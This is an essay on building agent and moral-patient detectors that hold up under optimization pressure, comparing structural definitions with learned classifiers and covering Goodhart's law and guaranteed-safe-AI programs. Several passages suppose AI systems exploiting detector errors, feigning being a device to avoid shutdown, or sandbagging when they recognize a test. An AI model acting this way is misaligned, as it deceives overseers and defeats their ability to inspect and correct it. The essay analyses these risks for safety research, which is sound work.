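# Structural definitions of agency and learned agent detectors under adversarial optimization

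## Detecting agents when something is optimizing against the detector

An agent detector is a procedure that takes a description of a system, or of a region of the world, and outputs whether an agent is present. Some detectors look for moral status instead, or for both. The output matters once a rule depends on it, such as one that lets a machine rearrange any region that contains no agent. There are two main ways to build a detector. A designer can define an agent in terms of causal, probabilistic or physical structure and check systems against that definition. Or the designer can train a classifier on labeled examples without specifying a criterion. In both cases, a powerful system that must obey the detector's output also has reason to influence it.

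Suppose an AI system plans a quarry under instructions not to harm any agent on the land, and a detector decides what counts as an agent. If the detector finds none, digging can start. Otherwise, the system must plan a detour or give up the site. The system compares many plans and picks the one that yields the most stone. Under some plans the detector fails, for whatever reason, to register the field mice in the bank, and those plans yield more stone than the plans that go around the bank. The system therefore favors them, even though nobody told it to deceive anyone.

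*HarvestBench* (2026) tests a small version of this trade by measuring whether language models operating a tractor will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals. In one encounter, sparing a pig takes 2 extra units of fuel. Under a neutral briefing, one model reasoned that the pig is "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". In the same encounter, under a briefing that also asked for moral conduct, the same model reasoned that the fuel was well spent. The moral briefing greatly lowered every model's kill rate, but only when reasoning was switched on. Whether the pig counts therefore depends on the wording of the briefing. A fixed rule with a detector would remove that dependence, and the tractor would use the 2 extra units of fuel whenever the detector classified the pig as an agent.

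People under a comparable rule have found ways around it. The US Endangered Species Act forbids killing a protected animal or damaging its habitat, which limits logging wherever the red-cockaded woodpecker lives. The bird needs old pine, so landowners can keep it away by cutting their trees early. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) studied over 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990 and found that owners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees and cut them younger. The practice may have faded, since Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of it in data from the 1990s. These owners didn't have to fool an inspector, because a survey of a felled plot would correctly find no woodpeckers. People can get around a rule this way even when the detector makes no errors, and each error gives them another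 way to do it.

### Agents, moral patients and three test cases

An agent here is a system whose behavior is directed at outcomes. Philosophers commonly require more. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports a common view that agency is the capacity for intentional action, meaning action caused by beliefs and intentions. Formal work in AI tends to focus on goal-directed and adaptive behavior, regardless of what produces it.

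A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, describe a moral patient as someone to whom others can owe duties not to do harm and to do good. Agency and moral status do not always occur together. A chess program pursues checkmate, for example, but few people think they can wrong it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers two routes by which an AI system might become a moral patient, consciousness and robust agency. It allows that one might be less confident that robust agency suffices for moral status than that consciousness does, but more confident that near-future systems will have robust agency. So a designer who uses an agency detector to protect moral patients is already measuring something different from what they want to protect, even before any optimization.

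A structural definition is an explicit criterion for agency in causal, probabilistic or physical terms. *First-principles definitions of agents* (Baltieri, 2023) sorts existing definitions into three families. Under prediction-based definitions, something is an agent if treating it as one helps an observer predict it. Causality-based definitions depend on a property of the system itself, and relational definitions depend on a fit between the system and its surroundings. A learned classifier is a detector whose criterion comes from training on examples and is not written down.

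Three objects recur as test cases throughout this literature. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any plug an engineer might choose, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so a good definition should call it a non-agent. The thermostat is the borderline case. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) points out that it can be described about equally briefly as a mechanism ("start heating when the temperature is too low") or as something with a goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The third is a mouse looking for cheese, which most people would readily call an agent.

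### Causal graphs in brief

Kenton and colleagues place a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, where it makes a choice D to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position X matches its choice with probability 0.75 and is the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The payoff U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables respond when someone sets others, and here it is D → X → U. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter swaps the probabilities of the cheese being on the right and left, these two figures swap too, and a mouse that learns of the change will go left.

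An intervention sets a variable by force. Lifting the mouse onto the right-hand square, for example, is written do(X = right). This cuts the arrow from D to X, so the chance of cheese becomes 0.9 whatever the mouse had chosen. Intervening differs from observing because seeing the mouse with cheese is evidence that it chose right, but we learn nothing about its choice if we hand it the cheese.

In the same graph, D and U are conditionally independent given X, meaning that D provides no further information about U once X is known. Some definitions of agency apply this idea to a whole system. They rely on a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, make the inside of the system independent of the outside.

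### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down when people start using it to control outcomes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In a crude version of the quarry detector, cameras record movement, and a site gets a high quietness score M if they record little. The target G is how free of animals the site really is.

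Regressional Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If M equals G plus a random error, choosing the site with the highest score selects partly for emptiness and partly for lucky error, such as an afternoon when the mice stayed underground. If G and the error are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, a site that scores 3 has an expected G of only 1.5. Someone who knows the size of the error can correct for it, so *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the variant that seems easiest to beat. But the correction depends on the shape of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum and finds only a weak effect for normal errors. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M, so pushing the score higher tends to lower G.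 A detector that is nearly right almost everywhere but wildly wrong on a few states has errors closer to the power-law kind.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and target holds in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. For example, movement tracks the presence of animals well in summer, but in winter the site with the least movement may be a slope full of hibernating dormice. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures either to a model too simple for the full range or to a real change of regime, as with hibernation. *Embedded Agency* calls the extremal variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the relation breaks suddenly as optimization increases.

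Causal Goodhart comes from intervention. Animals cause movement, which causes the camera record. If the mice are sedated, the record no longer depends on how many there are. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an intervention on an intermediary. Covering the lens sets the measure directly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical language model example, in which a learned scorer rewards long answers because informative answers tend to be long, and selection then produces length without quality.

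Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. For example, a landowner who knows that quiet sites get permits can make sure the sites worth most to him are quiet on inspection day. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's measure as M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and the error X is everything else in the measure. The other agent, who wants G_A, first selects states in which G_A · X is large. This happens when both factors are high or both are very negative. The regulator then selects for high M_R, which tends to remove the negative cases. In the remaining states, a large error goes with a high G_A. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this in its experiments because its models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that the regularities it measured might break down once models became strong enough.

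*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* recalls its author's earlier complaints that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and, more tentatively, that its definition refers to agents while the others are statistical. The author now more or less accepts a definition that refers to agents. Such a definition is awkward for agent detection, though, because one would have to know whether an agent is at work, which the detector is supposed to determine, before one could tell whether adversarial Goodhart is at work. It is safer to speak of optimization pressure, meaning search by any process for states of the world that change a detector's output in a wanted direction.

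A detector may also omit something entirely. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which a proxy covers only some of the features that matter and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. When the proxy is maximized, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. In Neth's example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, with the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is a loss for a world that started at (3, 3) but a slight gain for one that started at (2, 2), because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beings that a detector misses use land or water that the optimizing system could use to raise its proxy score, the model predicts that they end up with as little as possible. The harm depends on how low that minimum is, and for living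 things it is usually low enough to cause death.

### Evasion, spoofing and the source of the pressure

Evasion means that the detector misses a real agent or moral patient, and spoofing means that it counts something else as one. Which of them helps a system depends on the rule the system has to follow. The quarry system gains from evasion. If it instead had to leave at least as many agents on the land as it found, it would gain from spoofing, and the easiest way to comply might be to release a few thousand clockwork mice.

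The pressure can come from the system being inspected as well as from the AI system that wants the land. An AI system has reason to look like a mere device if inspectors would shut it down for being an agent, and reason to look like a moral patient if the law would protect it as one. To do either, it needs some knowledge of how the inspectors decide. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, notes that nobody studying a mouse has to worry about whether it knows what humans find persuasive. Researchers do have to worry about this with a language model, since its training data may well contain everything it needs to persuade them.

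A training process can produce the same result without anyone intending it. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which Google's language model LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. An essay in YFile (2023), a news site of York University in Canada, calls this the gaming problem, in which a system trained to imitate human text reproduces the statements that humans accept as signs of feeling, so those statements stop being evidence. Physical signs are no more reliable, since researchers at Imperial College London have built a robotic patient for training doctors that registers pressure and maps it to a pained face. Such signs don't show that feeling is absent either, so the question remains open.

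The essay proposes looking for deep architectural features that an AI system cannot game, though it adds that current theories of consciousness are not ready to identify them. This approach suits training that rewards only convincing text, because such training puts little direct pressure on those features. It is less suited to an AI that acts in the world and can rebuild everything in a region, since it can rebuild the architecture too.

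### Why average accuracy says little

If a detector misclassifies a fraction d of all candidate states, a search that draws N states independently at random finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − d)^N. When d is one in a million, this probability is 63% for N = one million and 95% for N = three million. A system that can simulate its plans before acting may be able to try a million of them using little compute.

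Random search is also the weakest kind of search. If states are described by 40 yes-or-no features and exactly one combination evades the detector, guessing would take on the order of a trillion tries. But if the detector returns a score that changes slightly each time a feature is set correctly, the optimizer can flip features one at a time, keep the flips that help, and find that combination in at most 41 queries. The detector's error rate d is about one in a trillion in both searches.

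A planner can choose a harmful plan that the detector missed without searching for the detector's errors. Suppose it has a million profitable plans that would harm an agent and 50 equally profitable plans that would harm none. A detector that catches 99.99% of the harmful plans lets 100 through. If it also passes all 50 harmless plans, two thirds of the profitable plans it permits are harmful, and a planner that takes the best permitted plan will probably take a harmful one. The detector's accuracy on a test set may not hold here, because the planner samples states differently from the testers.

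It is more useful to ask how many resources it takes to make a detector err. Finding a state that the detector gets wrong takes computation and queries, and bringing that state about takes material and energy. An evasion that spoils the stone is worth little to a quarry. A driver who can steer around a pig using 2 units of fuel has no reason to use 3 on disguising it, but the same disguise would be worth the fuel if an entire quarry were at stake.

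## The case for learned detectors

Supporters of learned detectors expect "agent" and "person" to be like "table", a word people learn from examples and apply with little disagreement, even though nobody has written a short definition that works. "A raised flat surface for putting things on" includes shelves and stages, and it excludes a table folded against the wall. "Agent" and "person" each name a loose cluster of traits, such as planning ahead or adjusting to obstacles, and a clear case can lack any one of them. A sleeping dog adjusts to very little for hours, and an ant colony finds a short route to food although no ant has a plan. A model fitted to many examples can weigh such traits against each other in ways too complex for a short definition.

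A definition of goal-seeking would have to settle several questions even for a mouse looking for cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, and whether it would still go for cheese that it could only eat later. A designer can skip these questions by training a classifier on common examples of goal-seeking. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that without exact criteria, it is harder to test how robust the classifier is.

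The argument concerns how people ordinarily use the word "agent", and a rule may need a narrower definition. Laws that set adulthood at 18 misjudge the maturity of many teenagers, but the test works well because nobody can change their date of birth. If "agent" has no short definition, any formula will get some clear cases wrong, but that doesn't show that a classifier would make fewer mistakes or that its mistakes would be harder to exploit.

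### What models learn from examples

In the 2000s the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the values of more capable machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that a superintelligence built this way would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a recognizer more accurate than any human would not mistake those for happy people.

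Later results in machine learning support part of Hibbard's argument. Image generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces without being given a description of what a face contains. Models also learn structure that nobody labeled. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) describes experiments on a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to represent the board, and researchers could read the position from its activations, the numbers a network computes in producing its output.

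A model may have an accurate concept of agency that the detector built on it doesn't use, because the training labels can also fit other concepts. If every agent in the training set moves and every non-agent stays still, the labels fit "agent" and "thing that moves" equally well. A detector that learned "thing that moves" would fail to identify a hibernating dormouse as an agent.

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that a detector trained on the labels will learn the intended concept. Most details of a system don't affect anything far away from it. For example, knowing where a mouse and the cheese are helps predict where the mouse will be in a minute, but knowing the positions of its molecules adds almost nothing. Any learner with limited memory, whether a person or a neural network, therefore benefits from keeping roughly the same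 summary. If "agent" is such a summary, different learners should converge on it, and a few labels would be enough to identify a concept the model already has. Wentworth has tried to make this precise with a mathematical object called a natural latent.

Learners that converge on a concept of agency may still disagree about borderline cases, such as thermostats, and an optimizer will search for cases that the detector misclassifies. The hypothesis also gives less support for detecting moral patients than for detecting agents. It predicts convergence on concepts that help with prediction, and knowing whether a lobster feels pain may add little to a forecast of where it will go.

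### Xu and Rivera's classifier

To train a detector of goal-directedness, someone has to supply labels, and no stock of systems with agreed labels exists. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, label each system by how they produced it. They work with policies, which are rules that give an action for every state of an environment, and they generate them in three ways:

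- Random policies assign actions by chance.
- Dense-reward policies are close to optimal for a randomly chosen reward on every state or transition.
- Sparse-reward policies are close to optimal for a reward on only some states or transitions.

Xu and Rivera treat the sparse-reward policies as the most goal-directed. A distant reward forces a policy to account for consequences many steps ahead. A sparse reward is also simple to state, which helps exclude convoluted goals that someone could invent to fit any behavior.

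The goal-directedness of a policy π is then the ratio G(π) = P(π | more goal-directed method) / P(π | less goal-directed method). Computing this directly would mean going through every possible reward. Xu and Rivera instead generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to estimate the probability p that a given policy came from the more goal-directed one. By Bayes' rule, G = p / (1 − p). If p is 0.8, the more goal-directed method is four times as likely as the other to produce the policy.

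The first test used 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Half were given policies optimized for a reward, and the rest were given random policies. The most useful feature for distinguishing the two groups was whether a policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Reward-driven policies did this less and reached states with more exits, which fits earlier theoretical work on why optimal policies tend to keep their options open. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. Neither could reliably separate sparse-reward from dense-reward policies in these worlds.

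For language models, Xu and Rivera used training losses in place of rewards. They fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies received a training signal from every token, meaning a word or piece of a word (a dense loss), and others from one random token per text (a sparse loss). They trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations. On models fine-tuned on a different mathematics dataset, it ranked one-token models as the most sparsely trained, ten-token models next and models trained on every token last. Accuracy exceeded 70% for the dense loss. The classifier also labeled a model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferred and rejected answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy, though Xu and Rivera call this result tentative.

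These labels record how a model was trained, and nobody has shown that a model trained on one token per text is more goal-directed than the model it is compared with. It may only have learned less from each text. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting quirks of fine-tuning, and that they have no ground truth to check against outside toy examples. The experiment shows that activations reflect the training method even when the dataset changes. This difference in activations reflects goal-directedness only if the assumption behind the labels is correct.

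### Whether errors can be trained away

Supporters also argue that a classifier is easier to correct than a definition. If the quarry detector misses field mice, someone can film field mice, label the clips and retrain it without first working out why it missed them. A counterexample to a definition tends to start an argument, because whoever proposed the definition can insist that the counterintuitive result is correct.

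Xu and Rivera found a case that tests this claim. In Taxi, a simple game in which a cab picks up and drops off a passenger, they trained another set of classifiers to separate policies by the rewards behind them. They then changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained cab policy they tested, so that the cab got stuck in loops and the policy was no longer optimal for any assignment of long-term value to states. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something else, perhaps how often a policy stays in the same state. But they also asked whether the test's formal definition of coherence was at fault, and found that ordinary training moved a policy further from meeting it.

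People can defend classifiers as well as definitions. Adding the damaged policies to the training set with a low label would be easy, but someone needs a reason to choose that label, and here the reason came from a formal definition. Errors are easy to correct through training when people can recognize them on sight, as with field mice. For a new kind of machine, or a being whose moral status is in doubt, people may not agree on the correct label.

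### Later detectors

Arghal and colleagues avoid the problem by training classifiers on facts they can check. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of 7 to 15 squares a side, and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict each square's contents from the model's activations. The probe identified roughly 70% of squares correctly. Its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones. A second probe predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing.

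Reading a model's activations can show whether it lacks skill or lacks a goal. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the map decoded from its activations. Some of these matches will be luck, since two of the four moves are often equally good, but many of the mistakes look like sensible steps on a faulty map. Someone who saw only the model's behavior might have counted them as evidence that it had no goal.

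A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they edited all layers at once, at certain positions in the text. Editing a single layer where the probes had worked had no effect. They leave the causal link as an open problem. An optimizer might therefore alter what a detector's probe reads without changing how the system behaves.

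*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) takes a trained agent as its model of agency and uses no labels. The system observes a scene and treats the changes as caused by an agent. For each action a that the agent might take in state s, it estimates the probability P(a) that the agent chooses the action and the probability q(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to state s′. The predicted probability of s′ is the sum of P(a) · q(s′ | s, a) over all actions. Training reduces the gap between prediction and observation while penalizing drift from the original agent's weights.

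In Kuhn and colleagues' test, the original agent had learned to collect food on a 15 × 15 grid. The system watched a different agent head for an edge of the grid while a decoy wandered at random, then had to do the edge task itself. Over five runs, it did far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and came close to the agent it had watched, so it must have learned from that agent rather than the decoy. But a decoy that moves at random is easy to tell from an agent, and a clockwork mouse that rolls toward cheese would be harder. They also have not tested how performance falls when the observed agent differs more from the original.

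Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a detector of this general kind can work across different systems, since the same goal can be realized in many internal arrangements. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tested whether classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Raw weights are a hard test, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing what it does. Xu and Rivera used activations instead, but all their language models were copies of one original, so the same activation probably meant much the same thing in each. A detector for unfamiliar systems would not have that advantage.

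### The dispute over human faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One step is that human values are fragile, so a future shaped by values with one important part missing could be almost worthless. Grace replies that one could call faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face, but systems trained on pictures of faces don't leave out the nose.

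Critics replied that the picture that matters is the one a face recognizer scores highest, and that it would not look human. Early programs that altered images to raise a classifier's score did produce nightmarish pictures. Defenders answered that modern generators instead draw typical examples from what they have learned. Even the most probable input to a face generator such as StyleGAN2 yields an ordinary face.

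Let p(x) be the probability of an image x under the generator, and s(x) the score a recognizer gives it. Sampling draws images in proportion to p(x), while an optimizer searches for the highest s(x), however rare the image is. Guided generation combines the two by drawing images in proportion to p(x) · e^(w·s(x)), where w sets how much the score counts. Suppose an ordinary face has ln p = −100 and s = 5, and a grotesque pattern has ln p = −1,000 and s = 50. With w = 1, ln p + w·s is −95 for the face and −950 for the pattern, so the face is overwhelmingly more likely. The two are equally likely at w = 20, and the pattern is more likely at any higher w.

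Defenders suggest that an AI could plan in this guided way while staying close to familiar situations. This would rule out many strange evasions at the quarry, but also a new machine that digs safely around burrows, because that is unfamiliar too. Critics add that many good futures would look strange today. The safeguard also relies on a learned estimate of what is familiar, which an optimizer might also exploit.

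Grace's comparison with generated faces addresses the worry that a concept learned from data will lack some essential part. It doesn't show that a detector will be reliable when it scores whatever a planner proposes, because a model can produce good typical faces and still score unusual images badly wrong. Many face generators learned from a recognizer that trained alongside them and kept adapting to their output. A detector that stays fixed while the planner improves is like a recognizer that stops learning while the generator continues, and critics expect that the faces would then turn strange.

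Some defenders of learned detectors accept that robust classifiers are very hard to build but question whether safety requires one that withstands every adversary. That depends partly on how many unusual plans the planner searches.

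## The case for definitions based on causal or physical structure

Supporters of structural definitions want a detector that stays reliable however many plans an optimizer searches. Their argument has five steps:

1. A learned classifier responds to features that accompany agency, such as movement.
2. Optimization breaks the correlation between those features and agency.
3. A definition that names agency itself leaves no correlation to break.
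4. To change the verdict, an optimizer must then make a system really gain or lose agency.
5. Fooling the test is therefore costly.

The first premise fits some of the evidence. Xu and Rivera's classifiers, for example, rated a cab stuck in loops about as goal-directed as one that worked. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to any test based on behavior alone, because systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. But the premise assumes that agency is more than the features. If "agent" names a cluster of traits, as "table" does, then a classifier that weighs all the traits correctly is responding to agency.

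The second premise is a matter of degree. A sedative quickly hides mice from a motion sensor, but living mice also use oxygen, and no drug stops that without killing them. An optimizer would have to ventilate the burrow to hide them from a sensor that measures oxygen. A designer can make evasion harder by choosing better features, without defining what is being detected.

### Whether a definition is also a proxy

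A definition must be correct to avoid relying on a correlation that optimization can break. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) favor explicit specifications in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but concede that it is difficult to write one without a substantial gap between what it specifies and what people intended. A definition of agency with such a gap only correlates with agency, so Goodhart's law applies to it too.

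Kagan and colleagues propose a partial definition of agency that sorts systems into three classes by how they turn an input I(t) into an output R(t). A Class I system only scales its input and adds noise, so R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t). A Class II system can have memory and can change the input qualitatively, but by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's past activity. Kagan and colleagues propose that an agent must belong to Class III, but they do not claim that every Class III system is an agent.

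If every agent must be a Class III system, a detector that flags all Class III systems misses no agents, and an optimizer that leaves the measurements alone can evade it only by making an agent stop being one. Spoofing remains easy, because a clockwork mouse with a self-adjusting part might qualify as Class III. A detector based on a sufficient condition can't be spoofed, but it misses any agent that doesn't meet the condition. Only a condition that is both necessary and sufficient prevents both spoofing and missed agents. It is also debatable whether being Class III is necessary for agency. A chess program that never learns from its games follows fixed rules, so it would apparently fall short of Class III, although its moves are directed at checkmate.

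People can also apply a definition inconsistently. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. Either classification may be defensible, depending on what counts as the thermostat's internal state. But an optimizer with any influence over how inspectors describe a device could steer them toward the description that yields the more favorable class.

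### What a competent agent must contain

Two theorems give the best support for the fourth premise. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns up the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. A system that kept succeeding after such changes would need to track what each part of its surroundings does.

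Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a version of this for an agent that makes a single decision with a known payoff. An experimenter changes the environment by local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value, regardless of the other variables. The experimenter can also hide observations from the agent, or pick among interventions at random with fixed probabilities. The agent knows which mixture of interventions applies. The proof makes two assumptions about the task:

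- The decision does not influence the environmental variables that determine the payoff.
- The best policy is not the same for every possible distribution of the environment.

For all such tasks except a finely tuned set of measure zero, the agent's optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all variables that influence the payoff. If the agent's expected payoff is always within δ of the best possible, its policies determine an approximate model instead. The model's error grows linearly from zero for small δ, though the model may omit weak causal links.

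The proof uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a mouse gets a payoff of 3 from foraging, reduced by 10 if a hawk is overhead, and 0 from staying in its burrow. Hawks fly only in clear weather, and then with an unknown probability x. An experimenter makes the weather clear with probability α, which the mouse knows. Foraging is worth 3 − 10αx on average, so if the mouse forages when α is below 0.5 and stays in when it is above, x must be 0.6. The switch also shows that the weather affects the hawks, because otherwise changing the weather would give the mouse no reason to change its choice.

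This theorem doesn't cover the earlier example of the mouse on the icy floor, because the mouse's choice affects its position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such cases. The survey *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, according to its title, gets the same result "even under mediation".

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. They assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, with at least two actions and with transition probabilities that never change. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, where n is called the depth. On every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least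 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method offers the agent two incompatible sub-goals, and the agent's choice indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. On the icy floor, where a move succeeds with probability 0.75, the choices of an optimal agent that handles goals of depth 51 determine that probability to within about 0.09. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent would need to handle depth 501 for the same bound. For an event with probability 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so even an optimal agent at that depth need not have learned that the event can happen.

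Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no world model, because the same policy can be optimal for such goals whatever the transition probabilities are. They tested the recovery method in an artificial world of 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, yet the method's average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes, and requires competence on a narrower set of goals.

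### Why a recoverable model can be hard to find

A model is recoverable in this sense if the policy contains enough information to determine it. The product of two large primes also determines the primes, but finding them can take an impractical amount of computation. Recovering an agent's model is difficult because of the experiments required. As Levine explains, the 2024 method needs unlimited exact queries to the policy, and nobody has proved how many observed actions would be enough. The experimenter must also be able to intervene on every variable in the environment, including those the agent can't see. The theorem also doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally, so someone inspecting the network may not find anything they recognize as a model.

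An uncooperative agent poses a more serious problem. Both theorems assume that the agent performs well in the situations the experimenter asks about. An AI system trying to pass as a mere device could fail whenever it recognizes a test. The experimenter would then recover a poor model from a capable agent and wrongly classify it as a device.

The theorems imply that a system can't remain competent across enough changes or goals without a world model. A system that evaded a test for world models would therefore lose some competence, at least while inspectors are watching. The theorems don't prevent spoofing, since a weather simulator contains a model of the world but doesn't pursue anything. They also do little to protect field mice. A mouse copes with foxes and winter but not with arbitrary changes to its world, so neither theorem guarantees that it has a world model for a detector to find.

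The last premise, that fooling the test requires a large sacrifice from the optimizer, fails when the real change requires little. If the optimizer poisons every mouse in the bank, their agency ends, and a perfect detector correctly finds no agents. If the rule sets a quota of agents instead, the optimizer can easily meet it by breeding mice. Losing its own agency is a large sacrifice for an optimizer, but the rule itself has to penalize removing the agency of others, for example by protecting every agent that was present before planning began.

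### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of engineering approaches that rely on explicit specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues describe three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, open to outside checking, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

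The guarantee can be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as computation increases. At the quarry, the specification might require that a plan have less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing an agent. This requires a definition of "agent". David Dalrymple (davidad) has proposed basing it on the boundaries that separate living things from their surroundings.

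Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such guarantees against an adversary. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridges, about 25% of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better engineering theory cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

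If two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Optimization pressure undermines the assumption of independence for two agent detectors, because the optimizer searches for plans that both detectors miss.

The approach can include learned components. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that come from a learning process, though a proof could then guarantee only that the system satisfies the learned criterion. Richens and colleagues suggest that models extracted from capable agents could help supply the world models such proposals need.

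### Whether proofs can cover the physical world

Critics object that a proof applies to a system of symbols and rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. To prove that a blast will spare every mouse, one would have to know how the rock will fracture and where each mouse is. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that the biology needed for some of these proofs is something like a thousand years of progress away. It supports formally verified software but argues that this cannot replace other work on AI safety.

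Defenders reply that a world model can be deliberately cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to overestimate a plan's possible effects where feasible. If the model assumes that every hole is occupied and that all rock within 100 meters of a charge will fall, a verifier can approve a plan without knowing where the mice are, although the quarry will extract less stone. This handles uncertainty about rock and burrows, but it doesn't help if the specification doesn't count mice as agents.

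Another reply is that AI systems are rapidly getting better at mathematics, so proofs that once took too much work will become routine. That would make it easier to check a plan against a model, but it wouldn't provide the missing facts about the rock. Even chip designers, who work with far more exact rules, often prove only the smaller parts of a design correct and test the whole on random inputs.

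### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI program, which davidad launched. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) described nine teams working on applications. One Oxford project aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

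The plan has since changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that he had halted the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team because he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. He proposed a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. A proof checker is much harder for a code-writing AI to game than a set of test cases, because the checker requires the code to be correct in every case, not only the cases tested.

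Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modeling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded davidad as director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The program runs until the end of 2027 and starts with cybersecurity. On the program's website, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA invited teams to apply by July 1, 2026, either to build and verify security-critical components or to carry out adversarial evaluation.

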